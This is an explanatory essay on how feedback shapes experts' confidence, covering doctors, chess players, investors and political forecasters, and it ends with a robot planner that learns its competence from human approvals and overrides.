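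Not hearing about mistakes can also distort a doctor's sense of which judgments to doubt. Suppose an emergency physician treats 500 people with injuries and 500 with stomach pain, and misdiagnoses 25 in each group. She hears about 20 of the mistakes in the injury group, because most people with a missed fracture come back within days, still in pain. She hears about only one in the stomach-pain group, because most people with a missed bowel disease see someone else months later. Her visible error rate is 4% for injuries and 0.2% for stomach pain, although her real error rate is 5% for both. If she trusts her experience, she will double-check X-rays but be too confident in her diagnoses of stomach pain.

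Dermatologists have a similar problem. They can send a patch of skin to a pathologist and get a definite answer, but they have little reason to do this when they feel sure it is harmless. In the study by Cartocci and colleagues, participants were confident about 57% of the patches they would only have kept under observation. A doctor who works like this gets firm answers mostly about the patches she found suspicious. If she is confident and wrong, she may not find out until the patch has changed, and by then the patient may have moved to another doctor.

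Even a single clinician can get both kinds of feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that psychotherapists may have ample feedback on their short-term judgments but get only delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. A therapist can see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but she may never learn whether the patient was still well five years later. Her confidence in her short-term judgments may carry over to her long-term ones, as with the financial analyst who also predicts share prices.

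This account fits the X-ray experiment, in which the researchers controlled the feedback and the interns' accuracy rose. It also explains how confidence could grow with experience while accuracy stays the same. But it is only a plausible explanation of why practising doctors are overconfident. None of these studies compared the confidence of specialists who learn their results within minutes with that of specialists who wait months. Meyer's physicians may have failed on the hard cases because they had seldom seen such patients, and then faster results on their usual patients would not have helped. The Brazilian students were overconfident on hard images before they had spent years in any specialty, so years of missing feedback can't be the reason for their overconfidence.

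The experiments also left out a kind of feedback that seems to have helped weather forecasters. The interns learned which diagnoses were wrong, but not how often they had been right when they rated their confidence at eight out of ten. Staal and colleagues mention proposals to send the final diagnosis back to the doctor who first saw the patient. If that doctor had recorded how sure she was at the time, she could compare her confidence with the outcome.

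## Do chess players know their limits, given near-perfect feedback?

Tournament chess players get better feedback than most doctors do. Every game ends in an undisputed result, usually on the same day, and players can then check each move with a computer that plays far better than any human. They also have a public rating that sums up their results. If clear feedback were enough to teach people their limits, chess players should know theirs.

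### How chess ratings work

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physicist, devised the rating system that most chess organisations use. According to *Playing off the curve*, which draws on the records of German players, beginners usually start at around 800 points and an average player has 1500. Experts have over 2000 and grandmasters over 2500. If D is a player's rating minus her opponent's, the formula for her expected score is:

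expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player can expect to score 50% against an equally rated opponent, 76% against someone rated 200 points lower and 91% against someone rated 400 points lower. After each game, her rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between her actual and expected scores. With the common multiple of 20, she gains ten points for beating an equally rated opponent, loses ten for losing to one, and gains less than two for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

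### Judging a position in five seconds

De Groot, and later Chase and Simon, explained chess skill by the patterns masters store in memory. In a newer version of the theory, the patterns a player meets most often grow into templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for details that vary from game to game. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested how much strong players can take in at a glance. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters rated just over 2000 to one player rated above 2800. Each participant was shown 56 positions from recent professional games and judged each one after seeing it for five seconds, too short a time to count the pieces one by one in a typical middle-game position. They used a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White.

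The researchers treated a chess program's verdict as correct and counted how many steps away each judgment was. The average error was 1.58 steps for the candidate masters and 1.17 for the world-class players. Ratings accounted for 44% of the variation in error between players, and the stronger players didn't take longer to answer. So quick judgments reflect skill, although the 44% would have been lower if the players had been closer in strength.

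The judgments were still rough. The researchers had chosen eight positions for each step of the scale, so someone who called every position equal would have been off by 1.71 steps on average. The candidate masters, who would beat an average player nearly every time, did only slightly better than that. Everyone was less accurate when one side was far ahead. Chassy and colleagues suggest that players have little reason to study hopeless positions, but the same pattern would appear if unsure players answered near the middle of the scale. The researchers didn't ask how confident the players were, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

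Fast games also show that much of a strong player's skill survives without time to think. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite a study in which players' rankings in five-minute games accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings at slower chess. But they doubt a better-known example, in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several masters or grandmasters at once and his results matched a rating of 2646 instead of his usual 2750. Simon thought such a drop small, but by Elo's formula a player rated 2646 would score only about 35% against one rated 2750, and the lower rating would have put Kasparov around 60th in the world.

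### First ideas and second thoughts

If strong players' intuition is good, the first move they think of should often be the best one they find. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) gave 34 players 15 seconds to choose a move in each of four positions. The players then had 45 seconds to list other candidate moves and another four minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters graded the moves with the help of a chess program, from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move).

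The ten masters, all rated 2400 or more, tended to think of their best move first, and their final choices were no better than their quick ones. Among the 24 weaker players, the order in which moves came to mind wasn't clearly related to their quality, and more time led to better moves. But the difference in how much the two groups gained from extra time could be due to chance.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 players, most of them weaker than Medvegy's masters. Again, the players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones. The players kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. The reported average grade rose from 2.3 under time pressure to 2.9 without it, so the extra thought probably helped, although Raab and colleagues conclude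 that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones.

These results matter for confidence because people tend to trust an answer that comes easily. A master who trusts such an answer will often be right. For a club player, how easily a move comes to mind may be a poor guide to whether it is better than the next one they think of.

A 2012 experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues suggests that even expert chess players should reconsider their first idea. They gave players five minutes to find the best move in each position while thinking aloud. Both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker group (average rating 1836) chose better moves than the first ones they mentioned.

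| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players were more than three times as likely to keep their first move in an easy position as in a difficult one, while the weaker players were only twice as likely. This could mean that the stronger players had a better sense of when to doubt themselves, or just that their first ideas in easy positions were good and held up when they looked more closely. Either way, the moves they switched to were better on average than the ones they gave up.

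Moxley's stronger players were well below the level of Medvegy's masters, but Vidulich and Tsang's own data suggest that even grandmasters need second thoughts. They compared the games of 20 grandmasters, with an average rating of 2671, in two versions of a Dutch tournament, one with about three minutes a move and the other with 7.5 seconds. They paired the games so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. In the slow games, the program found a better alternative to 20% of the moves, and the average mistake was about as bad as losing one pawn. In the fast games, it found a better alternative to 27%, and the average mistake was as bad as losing nearly one and a half pawns.

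This comparison used 104 pairs of games, whereas Medvegy's ten masters each faced four positions. The masters' failure to improve with more time is therefore weak evidence that more time could not help them.

### Is hesitation a sign of doubt?

Even grandmasters need time for some moves, so it matters whether they spend it on those moves. A player who senses that she doesn't understand a position will presumably think longer. If that sense is accurate, her slow moves should be worse than her fast ones, even though the extra thought helps.

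Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found this pattern in more than 215,000 moves by professionals. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory, and checked whether each later move was the one a chess program ranked best. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill between fast and slow players can't explain the result.

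In games where each player had at least two hours, the chance that a move was the best one fell by 2.3 percentage points with every extra minute spent on it. Some positions are harder than others, but the drop was still 1.8 points after adjusting for the time left on the clock, how much searching the program needed to do, and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. In games of three to ten minutes a side, the drop was about nine points for every extra ten seconds. The pattern also held after excluding positions in which the opponent had just captured a piece or given check, where the reply is often obvious.

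An earlier version of the study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), reports that in 80,359 moves from slow games, professionals averaged 2.7 minutes a move and found the best one 56.5% of the time. Each extra minute went with a 2.3-point drop in the chance that the move was best, so a move that took five minutes longer than another in the same game was about 11 points less likely to be best. A spectator who knows nothing about chess could therefore learn a little about which moves to doubt from how long they took.

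Moves made after longer thought can be worse on average even when thinking improves them. Sunde comes close to suggesting that thinking makes moves worse in LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a university press release, where he says that with difficulty held constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions." Suppose a player recognises 50 of 100 positions, moves at once in those and finds the best move in 35. In the other 50, her first idea would be best only 15 times, and careful thought raises that to 20. Her slow moves are still worse than her fast ones, although thinking improved them.

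| | Positions | Best move if she plays her first idea | Best move as actually played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, played at once | 50 | 35 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| Not recognised, played after long thought | 50 | 15 (30%) | 20 (40%) |

Her slow moves are much worse than her fast ones, but thinking still gained her five extra best moves, so she would do worse if she played every move quickly.

Sunde and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which a player gathers noisy evidence about her options until one seems good enough. She stops early when the evidence is strong. When it is weak she keeps thinking, and although the extra evidence should by itself improve her choice, she may still choose badly. Her slow moves are therefore mostly the ones for which she never found a convincing answer.

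This fits the idea that players know which moves are doubtful, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody asked the professionals how sure they were, and hesitating over a move is different from doubting it once it is made. A player may think for 20 minutes, find a plausible explanation of the position, and then feel certain of the wrong move. Oskamp's judges similarly grew more confident as they read more about their patient, but barely more accurate.

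Players may also be responding to a difficulty that the researchers failed to measure, since a position can be simple for a computer but confusing for people. Sunde and colleagues partly addressed this by using Maia, a program trained on human games to imitate human moves, and the result held. But if every professional would have struggled in the same positions, hesitation shows that a player can recognise a hard position, not that she knows her own particular weaknesses. Kahneman and Klein already accept that experts have the first ability. To test for the second, researchers could give many players the same positions and check whether each player hesitates over her own mistakes more than the other players' results would predict.

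A player's clock doesn't record all of her thinking because, as Vidulich and Tsang point out, she can also think during her opponent's turn. If she predicts his move, she may reply within seconds, having already analyzed it carefully for minutes.

A quick move is a good sign only if the player could have taken longer. Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches in which players had to complete 40 moves in 150 minutes. For most of the game, moves that took less than a minute weakened the player's position less on average than slower ones. In the last five moves before the deadline, the fast moves weakened it more. Fast moves made with five minutes or less on the clock were also much worse than fast moves made with time to spare.

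The champions made the fewest mistakes when they moved fast, but those mistakes were the largest, worth more than a pawn on average. They may have wrongly thought they recognized a position and seen no reason to check, as may have happened to the residents who repeated an earlier patient's diagnosis. But these figures include moves rushed before the deadline, so time pressure may explain many of the worst mistakes.

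### Eighty-nine points too many

A chess rating gives players direct feedback on their overall skill, yet they still tend to overestimate it. The largest study is Heck, Benjamin and colleagues' *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), which surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, aged 5 to 88, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence*, the players gave their current rating and the rating they thought would reflect their true ability, and predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches.

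On average, the players put their ability 89 points above their actual rating. By Elo's formula, a player with that advantage has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.599) = 0.625

She would therefore expect to win a ten-game match against someone with the same rating by about 6¼ points to 3¾. Heck and colleagues describe this as nearly 2 to 1, though the formula gives odds closer to 5 to 3. In *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Heck told APS Observer that he would not feel good about a match against someone 89 points stronger.

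If two players with the same rating each expect to score 62.5% against the other, they can't both be right, because their expected scores add up to 125%.

Any one of them could still be right, because luck affects ratings and ratings take time to catch up with improvement. Suppose a player is 89 points better than her rating. If her rating changes by 20 times the difference between her actual and expected scores, she will gain about 2.5 points a game against equally rated opponents (20 × 0.125), and less as the gap closes. She will need about 24 games to close half the gap and 50 to close three quarters of it.

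Heck and colleagues checked the overconfident players' ratings a year later and found that only 11.3% had reached the rating they claimed. How strongly this counts against their claims depends on how much they played. After 50 games, the underrated player in the example, whose claim was correct, would still be about 21 points below her true level on average, and luck can easily move a rating by 30 or 40 points. She would have only about a 30% chance of being at or above her true level. After 20 games, the chance would be below 10%.

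The players' long experience is better evidence against their belief that they are underrated. To stay 89 points underrated while playing 20 games a year, a player would have to improve by about 50 points every year, since her rating would otherwise catch up. Over 18.8 years she would gain 940 points, nearly enough to turn an average player into a grandmaster. Some children improve this fast for a few years, but most adults don't. Luck can't explain the average gap either, because it raises some players' ratings as it lowers others'.

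Perhaps players took "true ability" to mean how well they play on a good day. A player may feel that her rating reflects too many games she lost by blundering when tired. But her opponents' ratings also include games they played when tired. If she compares her best play with their average play, she will overestimate her chances even if she remembers her games accurately.

The hope of future improvement does not justify the claims either, because the researchers asked about the players' ability at the time. That hope may still have influenced the answers. A player who has just spent the winter studying openings may count the expected benefit before it shows in their results.

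The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated ones were calibrated. The psychologist David Dunning told APS Observer that people who lack expertise also lack the expertise to recognise this. That may explain why a novice can't see what is wrong with her moves, but it doesn't fully explain why she overestimates her ability. She can learn how good she is from her rating, without detecting her own mistakes, if she believes the figure and applies it to herself.

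It is also unclear why the top players judged themselves more accurately. Perhaps understanding the game helped them do so, or perhaps people who take their ratings seriously work harder on their weaknesses and so become strong. The survey can't separate these possibilities because it compared different players with one another.

These findings are consistent with Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, which concern skill. Chess has reliable patterns and clear feedback, and its best players have excellent intuition. But the findings count against the idea that anyone who gets years of clear feedback will learn to judge their own ability, since these players had nearly two decades of it on average.

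Chess players may still know which of their moves to doubt, since the survey measured only their overall self-assessment. The studies of decision time suggest that professionals, at least, have some sense of which positions give them trouble.

### Poker and bridge

Players of other games make the same kind of error, even though luck affects their results more. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked entrants in two Californian poker tournaments and a Portuguese chess tournament to forecast how they would rank. Both groups were too optimistic on average. The poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses, but the chess players' forecasts had some relation to their results, and stronger chess players made better forecasts.

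Poker players may still know their own skill as well as chess players do. A single poker tournament involves so much luck that even someone with perfect self-knowledge couldn't predict the result well. Chess players also know their rivals' ratings, so they can work out roughly where they should finish. The comparison suggests that people make more informative forecasts when a game is more predictable, but are still too optimistic.

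In *Unskilled and optimistic*, a study of bridge players by the psychologist Daniel Simons, the participants had a realistic idea of how good they were compared with others but still predicted better results than they achieved. They seem to have known their usual level but not relied on it enough when predicting their next game.

Other experienced bridge players have shown nearly perfect calibration on a narrower question, the chance of making a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of tricks in one hand. They could see their own cards, had heard the bidding, and soon found out whether the contract succeeded. Someone predicting a whole session has no cards to look at yet, so hope can influence the prediction more. The studies tested different people, but together they suggest that a player can judge a single hand well and still be too hopeful about the whole session.

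## What do stock pickers and political forecasters show about unpredictable environments?

Kahneman and Klein think that people who predict the price of a particular share, or political events many years ahead, work in zero-validity environments, at least "to a good approximation". In their view, these forecasters have almost no evidence comparable to the cards a bridge player can see before estimating the chance of making a contract. If they are right, nobody can become skilled at either kind of forecasting, but a forecaster could still recognize and admit that her forecasts have little value.

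### Why good news is no reason to buy

When Kahneman first visited a Wall Street firm, in 1984, he asked a senior investment manager who buys the shares he sells. The manager waved towards the window, apparently meaning someone much like himself. This puzzled Kahneman, because the buyer must think the price is too low and the seller must think it is too high, yet each knows that the other has the same information.

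Suppose a share costs $100, and a newspaper report shows that the company is worth $110 a share. Anyone who buys at $100 can expect to gain $10, so investors keep buying until the price is close to $110. Someone who reads the report the next day can't profit from it, even though it is accurate. The price will move again after unexpected news, but investors can't use public information to predict which way.

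As Kahneman points out, this theory isn't quite right. His former student Terry Odean studied 10,000 accounts of individual investors over seven years and looked for investors who sold one share and soon bought another. Over the following year, the shares they sold did better than the ones they bought by 3.3 percentage points, before trading costs. If prices were completely unpredictable, the difference should have been about zero. Investors who are reliably wrong must be responding to something related to future prices. Kahneman says they tend to sell shares that have risen, keep those that have fallen, and buy companies that are in the news. Anyone who traded with them could gain from these habits.

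### Twenty-five wealth advisers

A firm that advised very wealthy clients later gave Kahneman the results of some 25 professional advisers for eight consecutive years. He ranked the advisers each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to rank near the top each year, but the average correlation was 0.01.

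With 25 advisers, luck typically moves a single correlation by about 0.2, but it moves the average of 28 correlations by only about 0.04. A true average of 0.1 or more is therefore unlikely, so any lasting differences between the advisers were probably small.

The correlation would also be zero if all 25 were equally good, so it doesn't prove that they had no skill. Grandmasters with identical ratings would finish in a different order in each tournament. This comparison suggests another reason skill is hard to profit from in a market, where an investor gains only by being better than the people she trades with.

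The advisers got clear and fairly regular feedback, since their yearly results largely determined their bonuses, but it mostly reflected luck. The firm's executives guessed that the correlation would be low, but none expected zero. Neither they nor the advisers disputed the finding, but Kahneman saw no sign that it affected anyone. On the way to the airport, one executive said of his own work that he had done very well for the firm and nobody could take that away from him.

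### Do successful funds stay successful?

Twenty-five advisers at one firm are a small sample. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracks American funds whose managers choose shares instead of copying an index. In 2025, 79% of the funds that invest in large companies did worse than the S&P 500, an index of such companies. The table shows how funds ranked from 2016 to 2020 and from 2021 to 2025.

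| Type of fund | In the top half first, then in the top half again | In the bottom half first, then in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 40% | 25% |
| Medium-sized companies | 6% | 36% |
| Small companies | 15% | 49% |
| All American share funds | 30% | 29% |

Overall, past winners were no more likely than past losers to do well. Ganti and colleagues point out that only 30% of the winners finished in the top half again, well below the 50% expected from luck alone. But 36% of the early winners had closed, merged or changed their investment style, so they could not count as repeat winners. Of the rest, 47% finished in the top half again, close to what luck would produce.

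The figures for separate types of fund don't look like pure luck, however. Small-company funds that started in the bottom half were three times as likely to end up in the top half as those that started in the top half. The reversal was even sharper in the yearly rankings of large-company funds. Of 334 funds in the top half in 2021, 196 stayed there in 2022, but only 23 of those were still there in 2023. If each fund's result were a separate coin toss, about 98 of the 196 would have remained, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 15.

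This is probably because funds with similar shares rise and fall together, so the 196 funds' results were far from independent. Such shared movement can also make a group look skilled for a while. Among the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected from luck if the funds' results were independent. But among those in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there for the next four years, below the 6.25% expected from luck.

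Ganti and colleagues work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which has a commercial interest in index funds, but others report similar results. Morningstar's *Should You Buy Last Year's Best-Performing Fund?* covers funds based in Europe from 2010 to 2025. Of those in the top fifth of their category in one year, 25.0% were there again the next year, compared with about 20% expected by chance, and 24.6% had fallen to the bottom fifth or disappeared.

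*Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* confirms, for 1963 to 1993, an earlier finding that American funds with good returns in one year tended to do well in the next, but it finds no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018. The validity of an environment can therefore change. An investor who learned in the 1970s to trust last year's winners would have learned a rule that later stopped working.

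Rankings by raw returns may also obscure some skill, because returns depend on how a manager's investment style performed as well as on her choices. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic (2025) say their model, which compares funds with their peers and corrects a bias in the usual measures, identifies funds that continue to outperform for three years. If that result holds in later periods, some managers have lasting skill, but an investor would need a statistical model to recognise them.

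### Buying well and selling badly

A fund's total return combines hundreds of decisions, some of which may be much better than others. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) examined the decisions separately, using daily records of 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The portfolios averaged $573 million, and most belonged to institutions such as pension funds, which had hired managers to pick shares that would beat the market. The managers made about 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales.

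The researchers compared each purchase with putting the same money into a randomly chosen share that the manager already owned, and each sale with selling a different share from her portfolio at random. They didn't need to draw random shares, because the expected result of a random choice is the average return of everything in the portfolio. A good purchase does better than this average afterwards, and a good sale gets rid of a share that does worse.

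Comparing sales with the market index would have been misleading. A manager may have been right to sell a share that went on to beat the market, because the shares she kept may have done even better.

| Time since the trade | Gain from purchases, compared with random choice | Gain from sales, compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | +0.34 points | +0.03 points |
| 90 days | +0.58 points | −0.21 points |
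| 180 days | +0.83 points | −0.50 points |
| 1 year | +1.16 points | −0.80 points |

Suppose a manager sells $1 million of one share to buy $1 million of another. On these averages, her choice of what to buy earns about $11,600 more over the next year than a random choice would, but her choice of what to sell costs her $8,000, more than two thirds of that gain.

The evidence for poor selling is stronger than that for good buying. When Akepanidtaworn and colleagues left out the smallest 5% of companies, the gain from purchases fell to 0.46 points, just within the range that chance could explain, while the loss from sales grew slightly, to 0.86 points. Perhaps managers find their best bargains among small companies, where fewer rivals are looking, but the paper doesn't test this.

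These managers were also unusually successful. Their portfolios beat their benchmarks, usually broad market indices, by 2.6% a year on average, and clients tend to hire such managers for their past returns. Their results therefore don't contradict the poor record of ordinary funds. Fees also help explain the difference. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues cite Russ Wermers, who found that the shares mutual funds held beat the market on average, while the funds' investors did worse than the market. Most of that gap came from fees and trading costs.

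### Attention or feedback?

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the managers sell badly because they pay little attention to selling. "Buying is an investment decision, selling is something else," one manager said in an interview. Those interviewed described selling mainly as a way to raise cash for the next purchase.

The researchers propose that managers choose what to sell in two quick steps. They first notice the shares whose recent returns stand out, then tend to sell the ones in this group that they feel least committed to, often small holdings they had once thought promising but never built up. Managers were over 50% more likely to sell one of the best or worst performers in their portfolio than one in the middle, but they were not similarly drawn to extreme returns when buying.

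If inattention is the problem, managers should sell better when something makes them look closely at a share. Earnings announcements should do this, because their dates are known in advance and investors study the results. Sales of a share on its announcement day did 1.54 percentage points better over the following year than sales on other days, and seem to have beaten random selling. Purchases didn't clearly improve. But announcement days are rare, so these figures are imprecise, and purchases could have improved as much as sales without the study detecting it. Announcements also give managers new information, so they may sell better partly because they know more, and not just because they pay more attention.

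Comparing the same manager's sales in different weeks also suggests that the problem wasn't simply a lack of ability, which should have made her sales bad throughout. In the quarter of weeks when managers sold the most extreme performers, their sales did 2.20 points worse than random over the next year. In the other weeks, they did about as well as random. Sales were also worse when the manager's portfolio was doing badly or she seemed to be raising cash.

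The managers may not have corrected the habit because they got less feedback on their sales than on their purchases. Standard reports cover the shares in a portfolio, so a manager regularly sees how her purchases are doing, but not how the shares she sold have done since. One manager described deleting a company from the list of shares to research after selling it. This resembles the case of a manager who never learns how rejected job applicants would have done, except that anyone can look up the price of a sold share.

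The missing-feedback and inattention explanations could both be true. Missing feedback can't easily explain why managers sold better on announcement days, since they had no more practice at selling then. Inattention alone doesn't explain why they failed to notice, over years, that their inattention was costing them money. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could send some managers regular comparisons of the shares they had sold with the shares they had kept, and see whether their selling decisions improved.

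Even with perfect reports, managers might learn slowly. If a typical share's yearly return differs from the portfolio's average by 30 percentage points, a manager would need about 5,600 independent sales before a loss of 0.8 points was twice its standard error. The portfolios in the study averaged about 2,600 sales. The researchers could detect the pattern only because they combined hundreds of portfolios, which helps explain why individual managers missed it.

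By the same arithmetic, a manager would need about 2,700 independent purchases to detect a 1.16-point advantage in buying, so she is unlikely to have learned to buy well just by watching her results. She may have learned more from colleagues and from studying how businesses make money.

### How close to zero is zero validity?

If these managers can choose shares that do better than average, the validity of their environment is very low but not zero. Under the same assumption about how much returns vary, a share they buy has about a 51% chance of beating a randomly chosen share from their portfolio over the next year. That advantage is valuable to someone who invests hundreds of millions of dollars in thousands of trades, but it gives them almost no reason to feel sure about any single trade.

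The managers' success is also weak evidence for trusting intuition, because most of them choose purchases slowly, by analysing accounts, building valuation models and talking to company executives. They seem to rely more on intuition when selling, and their sales do worse than chance.

The study doesn't include confidence ratings, but a rough substitute is how heavily a manager had invested in a share compared with her benchmark. When managers sold small holdings to which they had given little extra weight, those shares beat random holdings by about one percentage point over the next three months. A manager's lack of conviction was therefore not a reliable sign that a share would disappoint. However, the size of a holding can reflect things other than confidence, and these figures cover only the shares managers sold.

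A formula can still be useful when validity is low. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where few borrowers default and those who will are hard to identify. Lenders have largely replaced the judgment of loan officers with formulas based on objective data about the applicant. Kahneman and Klein report that the resulting decisions are faster, cheaper and fairer, although any single prediction remains uncertain.

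### Ranges that are too narrow

People who can't predict the market can also underestimate their own uncertainty. In a study published in 2013, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked senior financial executives at American companies to forecast the return of the S&P 500 over the next year, and to give a low and a high figure that should have an 80% chance of containing the result. The actual return fell inside only 36% of the more than 13,300 ranges they collected.

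If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges had the right centre, a range that catches 36% of outcomes is only a little over a third as wide as it needs to be to catch 80%. The executives could have done better without any forecasting skill, using only a table of past returns. For example, if yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a range of about 51 points, centred on their average, will contain the result 80% of the time.

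The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone who answered the same survey was predicting the same market. The surveys covered only a few dozen different outcomes over about ten years, which included a financial crisis. The executives were also not professional stock pickers. Still, they could easily have checked how much the market usually moves, and the gap between 80% and 36% is very large.

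### Political experts

Tetlock began studying political forecasts in the 1980s and published a book on the work in 2005. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected about 82,000 of their forecasts. The experts gave probabilities for events such as a change of government, so he could check their confidence as well as their accuracy.

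Political forecasters' long-term predictions were no better than those of well-informed newspaper readers, and their confidence was often misplaced. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not happen.

Kahneman and Klein explain why long-term forecasts fail by asking how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. If history depends on accidents like these, political forecasters can't predict what will happen decades later, however much they know.

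The thought experiment shows that some outcomes are beyond prediction, but not that every long-range question is. Tetlock also found that simple statistical rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, were more accurate than the experts. A rule can only do that if the past contains some information about the future. The validity of the environment is therefore better described as very low than as zero, as with share prices.

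An unpredictable world also doesn't explain the experts' overconfidence. Suppose three forecasters each assess 100 political leaders, ten of whom will leave office within six months. The first knows only that about 10% usually leave in that time. The other two share some insight and can pick out a group of 20 in which six will leave.

| Forecaster | Chance given for each leader | Brier score (lower is better) |
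|---|---|---|
| Knows only the usual rate | 10% for all 100 | 0.090 |
| Has some insight and is cautious | 30% for the 20, 5% for the other 80 | 0.080 |
| Has the same insight and is sure of it | 80% for the 20, 0% for the other 80 | 0.132 |

The first two forecasters are both calibrated, and the second also has a little resolution. The third knows as much as the second but scores worse than someone who knows only the usual rate. A forecaster in a low-validity environment therefore needs to know roughly how often such events happen and how little her own insight adds, and she can know both without being able to predict individual events well.

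### A forecasting tournament

Thousands of forecasters came close to matching their confidence to their accuracy in a three-year tournament that Tetlock helped to run. They predicted the outcomes of hundreds of international events. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points on average. Training reduced their overconfidence, and working in teams made them more accurate. Among those who had both, the gap was only one point.

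As more information arrived, the forecasters' confidence also rose at about the same rate as their accuracy. They may have done better at this than Oskamp's judges because news about an approaching event usually makes the event easier to predict, while the patient's life history apparently contained little that helped answer Oskamp's questions.

The organisers asked about events whose outcomes would be clear, mostly within months rather than decades. They also required numerical probabilities, so nobody could say that something "might well" happen and later claim to have been right.

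They then scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score, which rewards people for stating what they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she states a probability of p, she should expect a score of:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

Her expected score is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.7. It rises to 0.27 if she exaggerates and says 95%, and to 0.25 if she plays safe and says 50%. A television commentator faces different incentives, since viewers may prefer someone who sounds sure and few will keep a record of the forecasts.

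The training consisted of instruction in probability. Moore and colleagues published the second season's materials, about 25 pages, in their supplement. The training's effect fits laboratory findings that people learn more from information about a task than from outcomes alone. Fund managers could in principle get similar help if their employers asked them to put a probability on each trade and scored the answers.

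We can't tell from the tournament which of its features mattered most. Everyone made short-range forecasts and received scores, so comparing forecasters can show only the effects of training and teamwork. Comparing the tournament with Tetlock's earlier study doesn't settle this either, because both the people and the questions were different. Volunteers who enjoy having their forecasts scored for months may have been unusually willing to admit uncertainty from the start.

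Even so, the results show that people can be well calibrated about events they often fail to predict. The tournament's forecasters had much weaker cues than chess players do, but their confidence was close to their accuracy. Skilled people can also be poorly calibrated, since most chess players overrate their own strength despite a regular environment and excellent feedback. The comparison is loose because the chess survey measured beliefs about overall ability, while the tournament measured confidence about single events.

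Although calibration was this good on average, Moore and colleagues found that the remaining overconfidence was greatest in the forecasts people felt surest about. A government would be most tempted to act on those forecasts without a backup plan, so good average calibration doesn't make every confident forecast safe to rely on.

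## How does a robot learn its own competence from human interventions?

Unlike the forecasters in Tetlock's tournament, nurses and fire commanders rarely have a record of how sure they were and what happened next. Engineers can program a robot to keep such a record by storing a prediction before every action and the outcome afterward.

A robot needs an estimate of where it will fail because its designers can't foresee every situation it will meet. An office robot may break fragile objects if it handles them without help, but it saves nobody any work if it calls someone to every door and corridor. Tests before deployment help set the limits, but they can make a robot look more capable than it is.

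Human takeovers are attractive data because supervisors already take control to prevent accidents, so recording when they do it requires no extra effort from them. The robot also doesn't have to fail in order to learn, since a supervisor usually steps in before anything breaks. She may also react to hazards that the robot's sensors miss, such as black ice. Her response is quick and fairly clear, as Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires. But a takeover shows what the supervisor would not tolerate, and she may step in when the robot could have coped.

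### Four levels of autonomy

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a robot planner that learns from such responses. One example in the paper is a robot that delivers packages around a campus and has to cross roads and open doors. The planner chooses each of the robot's actions and how much a human will be involved in it.

| Level of autonomy | What the human does | Possible feedback |
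|---|---|---|
| None | Completes the action for the robot | No signal |
| Verified | Answers a request before the robot acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, and takes over if necessary | Override or no signal |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No signal |

The four kinds of feedback are approval, disapproval, override and "no signal". When a supervisor watches the robot cross a road and does nothing, that is some evidence that she considers the crossing safe.

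The system uses these signals to learn a feedback profile, which gives the probability of each signal for a given situation, action and level of autonomy. If the supervisor has taken over twice in the robot's 40 supervised crossings of quiet roads, the simplest estimate is a 5% chance of an override next time. The profile also accounts for the robot's previous level of autonomy, since a supervisor who is already watching may be less likely to take over than one who has just looked up.

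The planner then adds up the expected cost of the journey, of operating at each level, and of the human's time and effort. Among the plans that use only permitted levels, it picks the one with the lowest total.

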